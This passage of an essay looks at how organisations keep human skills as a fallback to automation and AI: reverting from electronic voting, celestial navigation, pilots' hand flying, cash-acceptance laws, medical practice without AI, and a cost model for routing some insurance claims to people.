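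The two countries went furthest, and only they had a common rule. This fits the insurers' game, in which a firm that goes back alone loses customers to rivals. But towns do not compete for voters, and they hold elections only occasionally, so they might have gone back to paper even without a national rule.

Germany is an exception, because its court objected that voters could not check the count and did not need evidence that the count was wrong. Elsewhere, a failure seems to help reversal mainly when outsiders can demonstrate it. Dutch campaigners could get hold of a voting machine and open it, whereas outsiders could not easily prove the failures of Horizon, which Britain's Post Office kept through years of them.

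The table also leaves out organizations that wanted to go back but could not, so it cannot show how often reversal succeeds.

### Navigating by the stars

If reversal is easiest while people still know the old method, an organization could pay them to keep practising. In 2015, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation, which it had dropped in the late 1990s. Officers use a sextant to measure the angles between stars and the horizon, then work out the ship's position from those angles and the exact times of the measurements.

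A good celestial fix is accurate to within a mile or two, which is enough in mid-ocean but too imprecise for entering a harbour. Clouds can prevent a fix, and the method also needs a reliable clock. The Earth turns through one minute of arc every four seconds, so at the equator a four-second clock error shifts the calculated position by a nautical mile.

The revived course began with only about three hours of teaching. For a class of roughly 1,000 students, that is about 3,000 student-hours a year. The course also needs sextants, which cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each. No published trial seems to have measured how accurately these officers can find their position a few years later.

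Testing a skill only at qualification may not be enough to preserve it. International rules still require merchant deck officers to show that they can navigate by the stars before they qualify, but officers can then go the rest of their careers without using a sextant. When jamming of satellite navigation spread in the Gulf, shipping companies had to retrain crews in traditional navigation.

### Flying by hand

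Since 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required airline pilots to practise flying by hand in simulators. The training covers slow flight, departures and arrivals, as well as flying without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that the crew of Air France 447 could not handle. In 2013, the FAA expected the package of training changes that included this requirement to cost $274 million to $354 million and to bring benefits worth $689 million.

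Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged but not required airlines to let pilots practise hand flying on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, such as when the workload is low. Pilots cannot do this at normal cruising altitudes, where the closer vertical spacing of aircraft depends on automatic altitude control.

There is some evidence that regular practice helps preserve skill. *Flying the Needles*, the experiment with 126 airline pilots, found that recent practice predicted how precisely they flew better than total experience did. But the pilots had not been randomly assigned to practise, so other differences between long-haul and short-haul flying might also have affected the results. It is harder to know whether the guidance has led to more practice. In 2016, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots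 flew by hand.

### The right to pay in cash

Nordic countries protect an old payment method, cash, by requiring businesses to support it. Since October 2024, Norwegian shops have generally had to accept cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner, with exceptions such as vending machines and unstaffed premises. Danish shops must usually accept it too, though they can refuse at night. Sweden requires its largest banks to provide enough places to withdraw cash that no more than 0.3% of the population, about 32,000 people, live more than 25 kilometres from one.

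Cash is a manual fallback for the computers that approve and record electronic payments. Using it takes little skill, but it requires notes, tills, safes and deliveries, and much of their cost is fixed. If a shop spends 30,000 kroner a year on handling cash, each cash payment costs it one krone when customers make 30,000 a year and ten kroner when they make 3,000. Shops therefore have more reason to refuse cash as fewer people use it. A law requiring all shops to accept cash stops any one of them from saving money by refusing it first.

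The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a rough test of cash as a fallback. Many card terminals and cash machines stopped working, but people who already had notes could still buy food in shops that stayed open. A habit of keeping some cash at home would have helped more that day than a law protecting cash machines.

### Medical practice without AI

Doctors have general principles about keeping their skills but few specific rules about practising without AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the European Society for Organ Transplantation's position that AI "should augment, not replace, human expertise". A hospital that accepts this still has to decide how many cases its doctors should handle without AI.

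Each patient examined without AI may be worse off for it. Pooled trials of colonoscopy suggest that doctors find at least one adenoma in about 44% of patients with AI and 36% without it. If a unit examined 1,000 patients a year and switched the AI off for 200 of them, doctors would find no adenoma in about 16 patients in whom they would have found one with AI. Most adenomas never become cancer, but these patients could fairly complain if nobody had asked them before switching it off.

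In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI after it was introduced, far more than the 20% practice rule in Park and colleagues' simulations, but their unaided detection still fell. The fall may have had other causes. If AI did cause it, alternating between days with and without AI is not enough to protect a doctor's habits.

A safer arrangement is for the doctor to decide before seeing the AI's answer. A radiologist can record a finding, then look at what the AI marked and change the report before it reaches the patient. If this adds a minute to each of 10,000 scans a year, it takes 167 extra hours. Mock jurors have been more lenient towards radiologists who read the scan before seeing the AI's answer. But the practice is less demanding than working alone, because a doctor who knows that the AI will check every scan may not search as hard.

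Old scans with known answers avoid both problems. Britain's breast screening programme regularly gives its readers sets of difficult mammograms and compares their results, and no patient is waiting for the answer. This measures whether readers can still do the task without help. Establishing how much the practice itself preserves their skill would take a trial in which some readers do many more test cases than others.

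### Sending some tasks to people on purpose

All these programmes rely on someone to schedule the practice. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, would instead build practice into how organizations assign work. Their paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, proposes a framework for deciding which tasks should go to AI systems and which to people. An organization would give people some tasks that AI could do, so that they stay able to judge the results.

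In effect, this adds a term to the usual comparison. An organization would give a task to a person when:

V > (cost of the person − cost of the AI) + L

*V* is what the practice is worth to the organization later, and *L* is the expected loss if the person does the task worse than the AI. Most organizations leave out *V*, so their software will nearly always assign the task to the AI once the AI is cheaper and better.

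In the claims office, a person might cost $63 more per claim than the AI and make mistakes that cost an extra $7 per claim. Sending people 60 of the 1,200 weekly claims would then cost about $218,000 a year. Twelve handlers could each take five claims a week and spend the rest of their time on other work. If this practice reduced the cost of reversal in year five from $12 million to $4 million, it would be worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of needing to go back exceeded 2.7%. The proposal has not been tested, and nobody knows whether five claims a week would preserve that much skill.

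It also matters which claims handlers practise on. Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks partly by how easily someone can check the result and undo its effects. They call a task reversible if its effects can be undone, as with drafting an email, whether or not an organization could return the task to people. Tasks that are easy to check and undo are the safest to practise on, but a handler who settles only claims for cracked windscreens will not keep the skill needed to judge a suspected fraud. The office could instead have handlers and the AI decide the same difficult claims separately, with a senior handler settling any disagreement before the customer is paid.

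Handling a random sample in this way could also reveal faults in the AI. If the AI underpays a class that makes up 5% of claims, 60 random claims a week would include about three from that class. A steady difference between the handlers' figures and the AI's could become obvious within a month or two, long before the compensation bill reached $3 million.

### Drills that everyone passes

Practice can become a formality when people know what is coming. In an experiment published in 2013, Casner and colleagues put 18 airline pilots through emergencies in a simulator. When an emergency appeared just as it did in training, the pilots responded well and in similar ways. When it came unexpectedly, many responded late or wrongly, and their responses varied widely. An airline that looked only at the familiar version would have concluded that all its pilots were ready.

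Airport security has a better model. Software at many checkpoints occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Screeners cannot prepare for the test, and managers learn how often screeners miss something. The claims office could similarly mix old claims with known errors into its handlers' normal work. Managers would have to use the results for training, because handlers who expected punishment would have a reason to warn each other or flag everything.

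### Skill kept by a few

An organisation that keeps a small group of skilled people may still have too few to take over the work. If the claims office kept 12 practised handlers instead of six, they could decide 240 claims a week after the AI stopped. The backlog would still grow by 960 a week and reach 15,000 in just under 16 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for six handlers.

The 12 experienced handlers would be more useful as teachers. The office would need 48 recruits, four for each experienced handler instead of nine. But teaching would take time away from claims, just as it took time away from directing traffic for the American air traffic controllers who remained after 1981.

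A reserve can be enough if the organization decides beforehand what work it will stop doing. Suppose a fifth of the claims are urgent, such as those from families who cannot live in their homes. Twelve handlers could decide all 240 of these each week for as long as necessary, while the other 960 customers waited. The office would need to get the regulator's agreement to a larger backlog before the AI failed, because it would have less than four months to negotiate one afterwards.
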